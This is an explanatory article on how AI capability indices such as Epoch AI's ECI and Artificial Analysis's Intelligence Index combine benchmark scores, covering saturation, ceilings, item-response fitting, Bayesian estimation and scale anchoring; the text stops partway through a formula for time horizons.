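# Capability indices built from benchmarks: ceilings, anchors, and the treatment of saturated, unbounded and new tests

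## What a capability index is, and why benchmark limits matter to it

A capability index is a single number that sums up how well an AI model performs across many tests. Each test, called a benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Benchmarks exist for school arithmetic, research mathematics, software repair, office work, hacking and much else, and a model that does well on one may do poorly on another. An index lets a reader see roughly where a model stands overall and how fast the best models are improving. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks language models, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, each produce such an index, but they build them in quite different ways.

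A benchmark score is usually a percentage, but the useful range is often narrower than 0 to 100. The floor is the score a model would get by guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, that is 25%, so a score of 27% is almost no evidence of ability. The ceiling is the highest score a perfect model could get. It should be 100%, but if the answer key contains mistakes, some correct answers are marked wrong. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that scores may level off below 100% for this reason.

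### Why one benchmark cannot track progress for long

Models of different ability can all score 0% on a hard test or 100% on an easy one. As Epoch AI explains, a test distinguishes only the models that score between these limits, and models improve so quickly that they don't stay there for long.

Data Epoch AI published in 2025 for three mathematics benchmarks illustrate this. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME contains practice problems for an American high-school competition, and FrontierMath contains much harder problems, some at research level.

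| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B (July 2023) | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | – | 6% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium 3 (May 2025) | – | 32% | 0% |
| o3, high setting (April 2025) | – | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5, high setting (August 2025) | – | 91% | 27% |

(A dash means that the data hold no result. The "high" setting lets a model reason for longer before it answers.)

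GSM8K separated the small open models of 2023 well enough, but GPT-4 had already reached 92% in March of that year, which left only eight points for later models to gain. OTIS Mock AIME was of little use then, since GPT-4 scored 1% on it, and it became informative only as later models scored higher. By 2025 the top scores were nearing the maximum, and o3 and GPT-5 scored close together, although GPT-5 solved nearly three times as many problems as o3 on FrontierMath. FrontierMath shows no difference between GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3, although Mistral Medium 3 did five times as well on OTIS Mock AIME.

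A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so near its ceiling that it hardly separates them. According to Epoch AI, saturation usually takes one to three years. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Axios quoted in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, says that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

### Averages and fitted scales

The obvious way around this is to average the results of many benchmarks. Artificial Analysis uses a weighted average. Version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index, from October 2026, has nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category makes up a quarter of the total. Sebastian Raschka reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. The model's index value is the average of these scores, 26.0,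 allowing for rounding. Readers can check the calculation, or redo it with other weights if they care more about coding than science.

Problems arise when the tests change, as they must once the leading models score near the maximum. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis launched version 4.0 of its index, which replaced three older tests with harder ones. Top scores fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a*, although the models had not got worse. VentureBeat reported that the company intended the drop to leave room for scores to rise as models improve.

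The same thing happened again later that year. In June, Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, led with 60 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In August, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led with 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, saying that models had saturated it, and later that month it replaced two more tests. On the resulting version 4.3, Opus 5 scored 51 and Fable 5 scored 50. Someone who recorded the top score after each of these changes, starting in late 2025, would have the series 73, 50, 60, 63, 53, and might conclude that AI had become less capable.

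A new version of an index can even change the order of the models. Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on version 4.2, but they tied at 53 on version 4.3, which added two tests, and Astra scored higher on both.

Artificial Analysis rescores models when it changes the index, so comparing models on any one day is reasonably fair, but scores published before a change aren't comparable with those published after it. In September the company wrote that it had held back updates to keep the index stable through several large model launches, and that it was now updating early because the frontier was moving so fast.

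A fitted scale uses a statistical procedure instead of weights set by hand. The procedure estimates, from all the results together, how capable each model is, how hard each benchmark is, and how sharply each benchmark separates models near its own level. Epoch AI's version is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces it to item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, liken it to chess, where both players and puzzles have ratings.

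In the table above, Llama 2-7B and GPT-5 have no test in common, but GPT-4 took both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. It scored 92% on the first and 1% on the second, which indicates that OTIS Mock AIME is far harder. GPT-5 scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME, so it must be far more capable than GPT-4, which is far more capable than Llama 2-7B. Overlapping results like GPT-4's, from models that have taken two or more benchmarks, put the benchmarks on a common scale. With enough such results, the procedure can estimate the size of the gaps between models.

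A saturated benchmark can stay in an index of this kind because the fit accounts for how easy it is. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, which yield scores for 264 models. They range from WinoGrande, which Ho and colleagues expect strong reasoning models to ace, to a corrected second version of FrontierMath. The older tests connect the models of 2023 to those of today.

This method has drawbacks. An ECI value of 150 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' values, and Epoch AI warns that a model's value may shift slightly when results for other models are added. The method also assumes that a single number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues say is not true. They found that several Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than it predicted on one that involves images.

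The fit also depends on the floor and ceiling assumed for each benchmark. Suppose a test has a real ceiling of 60%. In a plain average, this lowers every model's score somewhat, which is a minor problem. A fitted scale, however, infers a model's capability from where its score falls between the floor and the ceiling. A score of 55% on that test therefore indicates a nearly perfect model if the analyst knows about the ceiling, but a middling one if the analyst assumes the ceiling is 100%.

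### Four situations at the edge of a benchmark

A benchmark's floor is usually easy to determine. On a multiple-choice test, the number of options gives the score expected from guessing, and Epoch AI rescales scores so that guessing comes out at zero. The ceiling is harder to determine, and the difficulty depends on what people know about the test.

**A known ceiling below 100%.** Epoch AI puts the error rate of the first version of FrontierMath at 43% for its main tiers, the ones in the table above. A perfect model would have scored about 57%, so Epoch AI rescales the scores to make that maximum count as 100%. With simple proportional rescaling, GPT-5's 27% becomes about 47%, which moves it from the bottom third of the range to near the middle.

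A benchmark may have a ceiling below 100% that nobody has measured. On GSM8K, GPT-4 scored 92%, while GPT-4o mini and a 32-billion-parameter coding model from the Qwen family each scored 91%. Faulty questions may have limited all three, or a better model might still gain the last eight points. Someone would have to check the questions to find out. Epoch AI describes its correction only for benchmarks with a known error rate, which implies that the others keep a ceiling of 100% until an audit gives a reason to change it.

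Some benchmark scores have no maximum. In AA-Briefcase, an office-work benchmark from Artificial Analysis, judges compare two models' work on the same task, and the company combines the outcomes with results on a checklist to produce an Elo rating, like those of chess players. To include this rating in a percentage average, Artificial Analysis counts 500 as zero and 2,500 as full marks, and ignores anything beyond either limit. The company chose these limits and says it may move them as models improve. Epoch AI instead left Elo-style leaderboards such as WebDev Arena out of its index, the ECI.

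**When nearly every model scores zero on a new test**, the scores show that the test is too hard for those models but give little idea of how much too hard. The next good model might solve a tenth of the problems, or reaching that score might take years. In the 2025 data, 18 of the 48 FrontierMath results were at 2% or below. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high because few models had yet done well on them, and they attach much wider uncertainty to those estimates.

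### What depends on these limits

When models reach a benchmark's ceiling, the first thing lost is the ability to compare them. Cybench is a set of hacking puzzles from security competitions. According to *Section 3*, an unofficial summary by the GitHub user hugobowne of an Anthropic system card (the safety report that comes with a model), Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic ran. On Cybench alone, the two models would look equal, yet Anthropic (2026) described Mythos Preview as a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many other benchmarks. Epoch AI had to combine about fifteen cyber benchmarks to judge the size of the jump in hacking ability.

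Misjudged ceilings can also distort estimates of the pace of progress, though less visibly. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year on their scale (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. That rate comes from the strongest model of each period, and these models tend to score near the ceilings of old tests and low on the newest ones. If several benchmarks have unnoticed ceilings, the leading models' scores will bunch together beneath them and progress will seem to slow down. If an analyst sets a ceiling too low, ordinary scores will look nearly perfect and progress will seem to speed up. A badly placed ceiling could therefore hide a real change of pace or create a false one, which matters more because Epoch AI hopes to use the index as an early warning. In simulations with made-up data, its method reliably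 detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, which would be useful if AI systems began to speed up AI research itself.

Benchmark limits also affect judgements about dangerous capabilities, where a wrong reading can do more harm. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tracks the rate of progress in cyber skills partly to inform how governments prepare. Axios reported that without new tests, policymakers and corporate security teams will lack a clear way to predict what models can do or whether they are safe to deploy. It quoted David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, who said that his firm had found the public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. Slater sells AI-driven security testing, so his claim calls for some caution, but the two perfect scores on Cybench support it for at least one test. *FrontierCyber*, from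 the testing lab Irregular, makes the same complaint in milder terms.

Anthropic has already used an index to inform a decision of this sort. It keeps an internal fork of the ECI, which it considered when assessing whether Mythos Preview had crossed its threshold for automating AI research and development. *Overview*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic judged the threshold not crossed, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. The index's trend had steepened by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where one placed the bend, and Anthropic attributed this to advances by human researchers.

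## How benchmark scores are turned into one number

The Epoch Capabilities Index rests on one equation, which predicts how any model will score on any benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as the model's ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C. α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. exp is the exponential function, and the result stays between 0 and 1 however far apart C and D are.

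If a model's capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D, the model should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, one two units above 88%, and one four units above 98%. Models the same distances below the difficulty should score 27%, 12% and 2%. Plotted against capability, the expected score forms an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

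Slopes differ a good deal between benchmarks. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, which sets models unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the published scale, but ARC-AGI's slope is more than twice WeirdML's.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
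| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI better distinguishes two models near 145, but WeirdML can still separate models that would all score close to 0% or 100% on ARC-AGI. Ho and colleagues connect the slope with how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a model that can solve one can probably solve most of the others, so scores rise quickly once models reach that level. If the tasks range from easy to hard, scores rise more gradually.

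### From exam questions to whole benchmarks

In item response theory, the method from educational testing, the same equation gives the probability that a student answers a single question correctly. C is the student's ability, D is the question's difficulty, and the data are a list of right and wrong answers.

Ho and colleagues use each model's average score on a benchmark instead of its results on individual questions. For example, MMLU, an exam of about 16,000 questions on many academic subjects, enters their data as one number per model, the model's average accuracy. They chose averages because many benchmarks come without results for individual questions, and they wanted to include those benchmarks and cover a wide range of tasks and difficulties. Earlier attempts to apply item response theory to language models covered far fewer benchmarks.

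Averaging loses information about which questions each model solved. Two models that both score 50% may have solved the same half of the questions or opposite halves.

The average also doesn't have to follow an S-curve, even when the results on each question do. For example, a test might have half its questions at a difficulty of −3 and half at 3, all with a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 0 gets most of the easy questions and few of the hard ones right, and scores 50%. A model at 1.5 scores only 59%, because the easy questions leave little room for improvement and it still gets most of the hard ones wrong. A single S-curve with a shallow slope could match that 59%, but it would predict 80% for a model at 6, which would score 98%.

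Ho and colleagues tested how much the shape matters by replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the S-curve 86.4%, and both had a typical error of about ten percentage points. The S-curve is therefore a reasonable choice, but the data don't favour it over the simpler line.

### Stitching tests together

The equation is easier to use by hand when it is turned around:

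ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(C − D)

Here p is the score, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 88% about 2, and a score of 12% about −2.

Suppose every slope is 1. Model A scores 88% on test X and 12% on test Y, so its capability is about 2 units above X's difficulty and about 2 units below Y's. Test Y is therefore about 4 units harder than test X. Model B has taken only test Y and scored 50%, so its capability equals Y's difficulty. That places B about 2 units above A and 4 units above X. If B takes test X, it should score about 98%.

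All of this depends on model A having taken both tests. If A had skipped test Y, nothing in the data would connect the two tests, and B could be far better or far worse than A. Even with hundreds of models, if they fall into two groups with no benchmark in common, the scores can't show how the groups compare.

One model that has taken both tests is enough to calculate the gap between them, but the estimate isn't very reliable. Suppose a third model scores 92% on X and 8% on Y. Its scores alone would put the tests 4.9 units apart. The best fit to both its scores and model A's is a gap of 4.4 units, which raises B's lead over A from 2 units to 2.2, although neither A nor B has been retested. ECI values shift for the same reason when Epoch AI adds results for other models.

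Real slopes are unknown too, so more overlap is needed. Model A's 12% on test Y could mean that Y is slightly too hard for it and has a steep slope, or that Y is much too hard for it and has a shallow slope. Results from several models of different strengths are needed to tell which explanation is right.

### Choosing a zero and a unit

In the first version of the example, tests X and Y could have difficulties of 0 and 4, and models A and B capabilities of 2 and 4. Adding 100 to all four numbers changes none of the predicted scores, since the gaps stay the same. Multiplying all four by 5 also leaves the predictions unchanged, as long as every slope shrinks from 1 to 0.2. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. Because many sets of numbers fit the data equally well, someone has to choose where zero lies and how large a unit is.

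Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 common-sense test in which models fill a gap in a sentence, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65. The estimates barely changed when they used other benchmarks instead of WinoGrande.

In the current version of the index, Epoch AI fixes the location by requiring the difficulties of all benchmarks to add up to zero, and the unit by requiring the geometric mean of the slopes to be 1, so neither relies on a single benchmark. It then converts the results to the published scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

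### The original fit

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, an average of about seven per model. A complete table would have had 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of it was empty. From these scores, they had to estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. They had already set two of these values for WinoGrande, which left 253 to estimate.

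They estimated the unknowns by least squares. The computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and calculates a predicted score for each model on each benchmark. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted and real scores, then adjusts all the unknowns to reduce this total. It repeats these steps until the total stops falling, which takes a few seconds.

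The total also includes a small penalty for large values, known as L² regularization. Without it, a model that scored 100% on every test it took would have no finite capability estimate, because the S-curve never reaches 100%. Because the penalty depends on the size of the numbers, the choice of WinoGrande could slightly affect this fit. Without the penalty, that choice would only have relabelled the scale.

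Epoch AI had run five of the benchmarks itself, using the same set-up for each model. The other results came from outside sources, often with varying set-ups. Ho and colleagues excluded systems that developers had built around a model for one particular benchmark. Such systems are common on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. They are rarely run on other benchmarks, so their results do little to connect benchmarks, and their specialised scores could make the underlying model look more capable than it is.

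The fit predicted scores fairly well where it had enough data. It explained 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25. The estimated pace of progress was stable when Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and repeated the fit 100 times. The median estimate was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

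Adding about 100 results for models from before 2023 lowered the estimated pace to 0.42 units a year, outside the range found by dropping benchmarks. Ho and colleagues trust this figure less because only a handful of models from those years had results, and old and new tests were only weakly linked. Epoch AI excludes these models from the index for the same reason.

Least squares alone gives a single best value for each unknown, with no measure of its uncertainty. To get error bars, Ho and colleagues moved one model's capability away from its best value until the total error had grown by 5%. The resulting range shows roughly which estimates are uncertain, but the 5% threshold was their own choice, and the range doesn't correspond to a definite probability.

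### The Bayesian fit

Epoch AI replaced this procedure in November 2026, as Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry announced in a report dated 4 November. It made the change because the new method has better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models, according to its page on Barry, who heads its Capabilities Tracking team. Barry, who had often written about the index as an independent statistical consultant, announced in *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost* (2026) that he would join the organisation in May to manage it.

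A Bayesian fit uses the same equation for the expected score as before, but it keeps a large collection of possible answers and gives more weight to those that match the scores better. The estimate of a model's capability is secure if it is about the same in nearly all the plausible answers, and uncertain if it varies widely among them.

To judge how plausible an answer is, the fit needs a rule for how far real scores stray from expected ones. Epoch AI uses the beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and so suits scores. Its centre is the expected score, μ, and its spread is

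standard deviation = 2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

where σ is the noise level of the benchmark in question. If σ is 0.1, a model with an expected score of 50% will typically land within about 10 points of it. At an expected score of 90% the standard deviation is 6 points, and at 99% it is only 2. The spread has to narrow in this way, since a model that should score 99% can't beat that by more than a point.

The score follows a Beta(μk, (1 − μ)k) distribution, with k = (1 − 4σ²) / (4σ²). For σ = 0.1, k is 24. The beta distribution doesn't allow scores of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first changes them to 0.001 and 0.999.

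Each benchmark has its own σ because scores are more erratic on some benchmarks than on others. The least-squares fit counts a ten-point error equally on every benchmark, while the Bayesian fit gives it less weight on benchmarks where errors of that size are common.

A Bayesian fit also needs priors, which are assumptions about the unknowns before any scores are considered. For capability and difficulty, Epoch AI uses a very loose prior in which all values from −50 to 50 on the fitting scale are equally likely. For slopes and noise levels, it uses a hierarchical prior, which means the fit uses all the benchmarks together to estimate how much slopes usually vary and how noisy a typical benchmark is. Benchmarks with few results then get values close to the typical ones, while those with many results can depart from them.

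The priors include no information about a model's release date, developer or training compute, so if the index shows later models getting better, that pattern comes from the benchmark scores.

No formula gives the plausible answers directly, so a program samples them. Each sample, or draw, is a full set of capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels. Epoch AI runs four separate chains of at least 1,000 draws each and accepts the result only if the chains agree closely.

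The unknowns are hard to sample because they depend on one another. If a draw has a higher difficulty for a benchmark, it must usually also have higher capabilities for the models that did well on it. With the sampler's ordinary settings, the program therefore needed about 12,000 draws per chain. Epoch AI now starts with a short pilot run that measures how the unknowns vary together, which lets the main run use far fewer draws.

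A model's published ECI is its average across the draws. The 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so according to the fit there is a 90% chance that the model's capability lies inside it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval, because the conversion puts them at 130 and 150 in every draw. Other models' intervals show the uncertainty in their position relative to these two.

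Epoch AI had already published 90% intervals before the change. In September 2026 it put OpenAI's o3 at 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro of March 2025 at 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The intervals overlap, but the overlap doesn't show how likely o3 is to be the more capable model. Errors in the two estimates may be correlated, for example if both models took a benchmark that is harder than the fit estimates. The share of Bayesian draws in which o3 has the higher capability gives an estimate of the probability that it is more capable.

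### Which scores count

The data have grown since the original paper, and the index included 59 benchmarks as of September 2026. Epoch AI ran 13 of these itself, took scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and used scores reported by the models' developers for the other 14, which are mostly older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K.

A model often has several scores on the same benchmark, because testers run it with different amounts of thinking time or through different providers. Epoch AI uses the highest score, because it wants the index to reflect the best a model can do. It combines results only for models with the same name and release date, so two versions of GPT-4o from different months remain separate.

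Taking the best score avoids penalising a model because somebody tested it on a weak setting. But the model's ECI may then reflect a combination of settings that no user ever runs, such as one for mathematics and another for coding. Repeated testing also tends to raise the best score. If four runs differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best will average about 5 points above the model's true level. Popular models probably gain the most because people test them in more ways.

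A model needs at least four benchmark scores to enter the index. A single score is enough to solve the equation for C once the benchmark's difficulty and slope are known, but one unlucky run or one unusual strength would then decide the model's position. Ho and colleagues also set a minimum of four. When they relaxed it, most estimates stayed about the same, but more models ended up with implausibly high or low values. The current version also requires at least four of the scores to be between 0.1 and 0.9 after rescaling for each benchmark's floor and ceiling.

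Scores from developers may introduce bias, because a company can publish its best results and omit the rest. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges this and says that Epoch's own tests and independent leaderboards partly remedy it, since they report results whether or not the model does well.

A developer may also train its models with particular benchmarks in mind. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing nine recent benchmarks for which at least one leading developer had reported results with ten for which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first set, equal to about two and a half months of progress at the frontier. Random divisions of the same benchmarks often gave differences nearly as large, so the result isn't statistically significant. With so few benchmarks, though, the test could easily have missed a real effect. Epoch AI thinks there is some evidence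 that developers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index may understate how far these models trail closed ones.

### Can one number describe a model?

The equation has one C for each model, which implies that a model's strength at coding also predicts its strength at mathematics, geography and everything else. One way to test this is to look for patterns in the fit's errors. If the errors were random, a model that did better than predicted on one coding test would be no more likely to do so on another.

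Some Claude models scored higher on coding than the original fit predicted, and several scored lower on images. Google's models showed the opposite pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, and Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, where models work out where a photograph was taken. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

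Greg Burnham of Epoch AI reached a similar result with a different method in 2025. He applied principal component analysis to essentially the same scores. This technique looks for the few patterns that account for most of the differences in a table of data. According to Ho and colleagues, two patterns explained most of the variation. The first was close to the general capability that their method measures. The second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

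This specialisation continued in 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that most generations of Claude had done better on software engineering than expected from their general ECI, and worse on mathematics, although the mathematics gap had shrunk to within a point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. In September, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on a version that uses only software engineering benchmarks.

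The best models had been gaining about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a difference of three points equals less than three months of progress. An error of that size hardly affects a trend over several years, but it can easily determine which of two leading models comes first. The general ranking would have misled a company choosing a coding assistant in September 2026.

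The Bayesian fit doesn't remove the problem. If a benchmark tests an unusual skill, models' scores on it will often differ from what their general capability predicts, and the fit will treat these differences as noise. In the middle of a benchmark's range, its weight in estimating a model's capability rises roughly with the square of its slope and falls with the square of its noise level. A benchmark that agrees with most of the others therefore counts for more than one that measures something different. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its own field.

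Ho and colleagues suggest that further work could estimate two or more capabilities per model, which would describe specialized models better. This would mean estimating more unknowns from the same scores. In their data set, which has only about seven scores per model, a second capability would have added 179 unknowns, plus at least one more per benchmark for how much it depends on each capability.

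### Counting the same evidence twice

Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering them separately gives it about twice its former weight. The questions and answers don't change, but the fit now has two scores from the benchmark instead of one.

For example, suppose a model is scored on two benchmarks with equal slopes. Its first score implies a capability of 1 and its second implies 3, so the fitted estimate is about 2. Splitting the second benchmark into two gives one score that implies 1 and two that imply 3, which raises the estimate to about 2.3.

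Splitting a benchmark in two can also narrow a model's uncertainty interval in a Bayesian fit, even though the split adds no new information, because the fit treats the halves as independent evidence. If the halves are noisier than the whole because each has fewer questions, the extra noise will offset some of this narrowing. It won't do so when the model is especially good at that kind of question, since that ability raises both scores together.

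The same thing can happen without anyone splitting a test on purpose. FrontierMath has four entries in the benchmark list because Epoch AI separates the hardest tier from the rest and keeps both the old and the corrected versions. When a model has taken both versions, Epoch AI uses only the corrected score, so no model has more than two FrontierMath scores in the fit. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 also count separately, as do two versions of OSWorld, a test of computer use. Keeping such pairs is useful because a harder sequel can separate models that the first version no longer can, but it gives extra weight to the skills that both versions test.

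Ho and colleagues would like to solve this by collecting results for individual questions, so that each question counts once no matter how the questions are grouped into benchmarks. But MMLU, with its 16,000 questions, would then far outweigh most other tests, and someone would still have to decide how much a school-style exam should count relative to a few hundred problems in research mathematics.

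## How the scale is anchored and what its points mean

Epoch AI converts fitted capabilities to published values with a straight line. Two models fix that line, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other value follows:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C₁) / (C₂ − C₁)

C is the model's capability on the fitting scale, C₁ is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and C₂ is GPT-5's. One ECI point is a twentieth of the difference in capability between those two models.

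Ho and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. That difference of 0.84 units corresponds to 20 points on the index, so one unit is about 23.8 points. OpenAI's o3, at 2.51, is 0.70 units, or 16.7 points, above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which puts it at 146.7. This conversion is only an illustration, because the public index uses later fits with more data, but the results are close to the values Epoch AI published in September 2026.

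| Model | Capability in Ho and colleagues' fit | Converted | Published, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 | 130 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.6 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 | 150 |

The same factor turns their estimate of frontier progress, 0.55 units a year, into about 13 points a year. It also puts the zero of their scale, which is the difficulty of WinoGrande, at about 87 points. Neither 87 nor 0 marks zero capability, so it makes no sense to say that GPT-5, at 150, is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130. The scale also has no maximum, and Epoch AI compares it in this respect to Elo ratings.

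### What two fixed models do to the error bars

The two anchors have no error bars, but Epoch AI knows their capabilities no more precisely than those of other models with similar data. Any error in placing the anchors carries over into the other models' values.

An error in an anchor's estimated capability shifts other models' scores by an amount that depends on their distance from the anchors. Suppose GPT-5 is one point more capable than the fit estimates. The true gap between the anchors is then 21 points on the old scale instead of 20, and resetting it to 20 shrinks all distances from Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about 5%. A score of 140 falls by half a point. The score of Claude Fable 5, which Epoch AI had at 162.5 in September 2026, falls by about 1.5 points, even if the fit had placed that model perfectly. A score of 166, where GPT-6 Astra stood later that month, falls by about 1.7 points.

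The published 90% intervals widen above 150. In the September table, the interval was 2.3 points for GPT-5.1, 3.8 for Gemini 3 Pro, 5.1 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 6.4 for Claude Fable 5. The anchors probably explain only part of this, since the newest models also have fewer informative scores. Below 130 the intervals widen much more, to 16 points for Llama 2-7B.

Stretching the scale hardly affects the gap between models with similar scores, though. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, and the same error in GPT-5's position would lower the scores of GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 by almost exactly the same amount, so the gap between them would stay at about 0.8 points.

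### Drift between editions

Three editions of Epoch AI's data show how much published values change from one refit to the next. An early edition includes models up to September 2025, and another includes models up to December 2025.

| Model | Models to September 2025 | Models to December 2025 | September 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98.4 | 94.5 | 98.4 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 125.8 | 126.2 |
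| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 142.5 | 146.4 | 146.9 |
| o3 | 144.3 | 146.8 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 152.0 | 153.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 154.0 | 153.1 |

The jumps for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after the first edition are probably due in part to a change in what counts as a model. The first edition rated each setting separately, so the table shows o3 on its high setting and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with one particular thinking budget. Later editions give one value per model. This change also affected the upper anchor. In a discussion of its launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI specified that the model at 150 was GPT-5 on its medium setting. The high setting scored slightly lower at the time, at 149.6. By the December edition, 150 was the score for GPT-5 as a whole.

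Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by two points in the December edition but trailed it by a fraction of a point in September. Both September values were well inside the 90% intervals from December, so those intervals had already shown that the order was uncertain, but anyone who had reported only the ranking would have had to reverse it.

The scores of frontier models also change between editions. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the record with 161, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro at 160. By September both scores had risen by between one and two points, and Fable 5 still led by about one. A reader who compared GPT-6 Astra's 166 with Fable 5's June score of 161 would overstate the improvement by more than a point. Comparisons are safer when both values come from the same edition.

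The anchors have stayed at 130 and 150, including when Epoch AI adopted the Bayesian fit. At launch, a reader asked how Epoch AI would re-base the index over time, and it called keeping them fixed a "rough plan". It still says that it may revisit the calibration points. Moving the upper anchor to a newer model would narrow the intervals at the frontier and widen them around GPT-5, without changing the order of the models or their relative distances.

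### Points as test scores and as generations of models

The benchmark curves turn an ECI value back into expected test scores, and Epoch AI publishes them with the real results behind them.

Each curve describes an average model, and individual models can score far from it. In Epoch AI's early edition, o3-mini on its medium setting and one setting of Claude Opus 4.1 both had an ECI of 138.6, but o3-mini scored 64% on the OTIS Mock AIME mathematics problems and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 40%. Epoch AI's intervals around the curves cover uncertainty about the expected score, and it warns that individual models may fall outside them.

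Ho and colleagues suggest thinking in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", since many researchers have used both models. On their scale the jump is 1.05 units, or about 25 points, and o1-mini is half a jump above GPT-4. They acknowledge that people's impressions of models are vague, and that knowing a future system is two jumps ahead of today's best doesn't show which tasks it could do.

### Points as hours of human work

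Ho and colleagues therefore also tried to translate capability into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR, which tests how well AI systems work on their own, publishes estimates of these horizons.

They took the models for which METR had a time horizon, fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of them, and tested it on the rest. The result was

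time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

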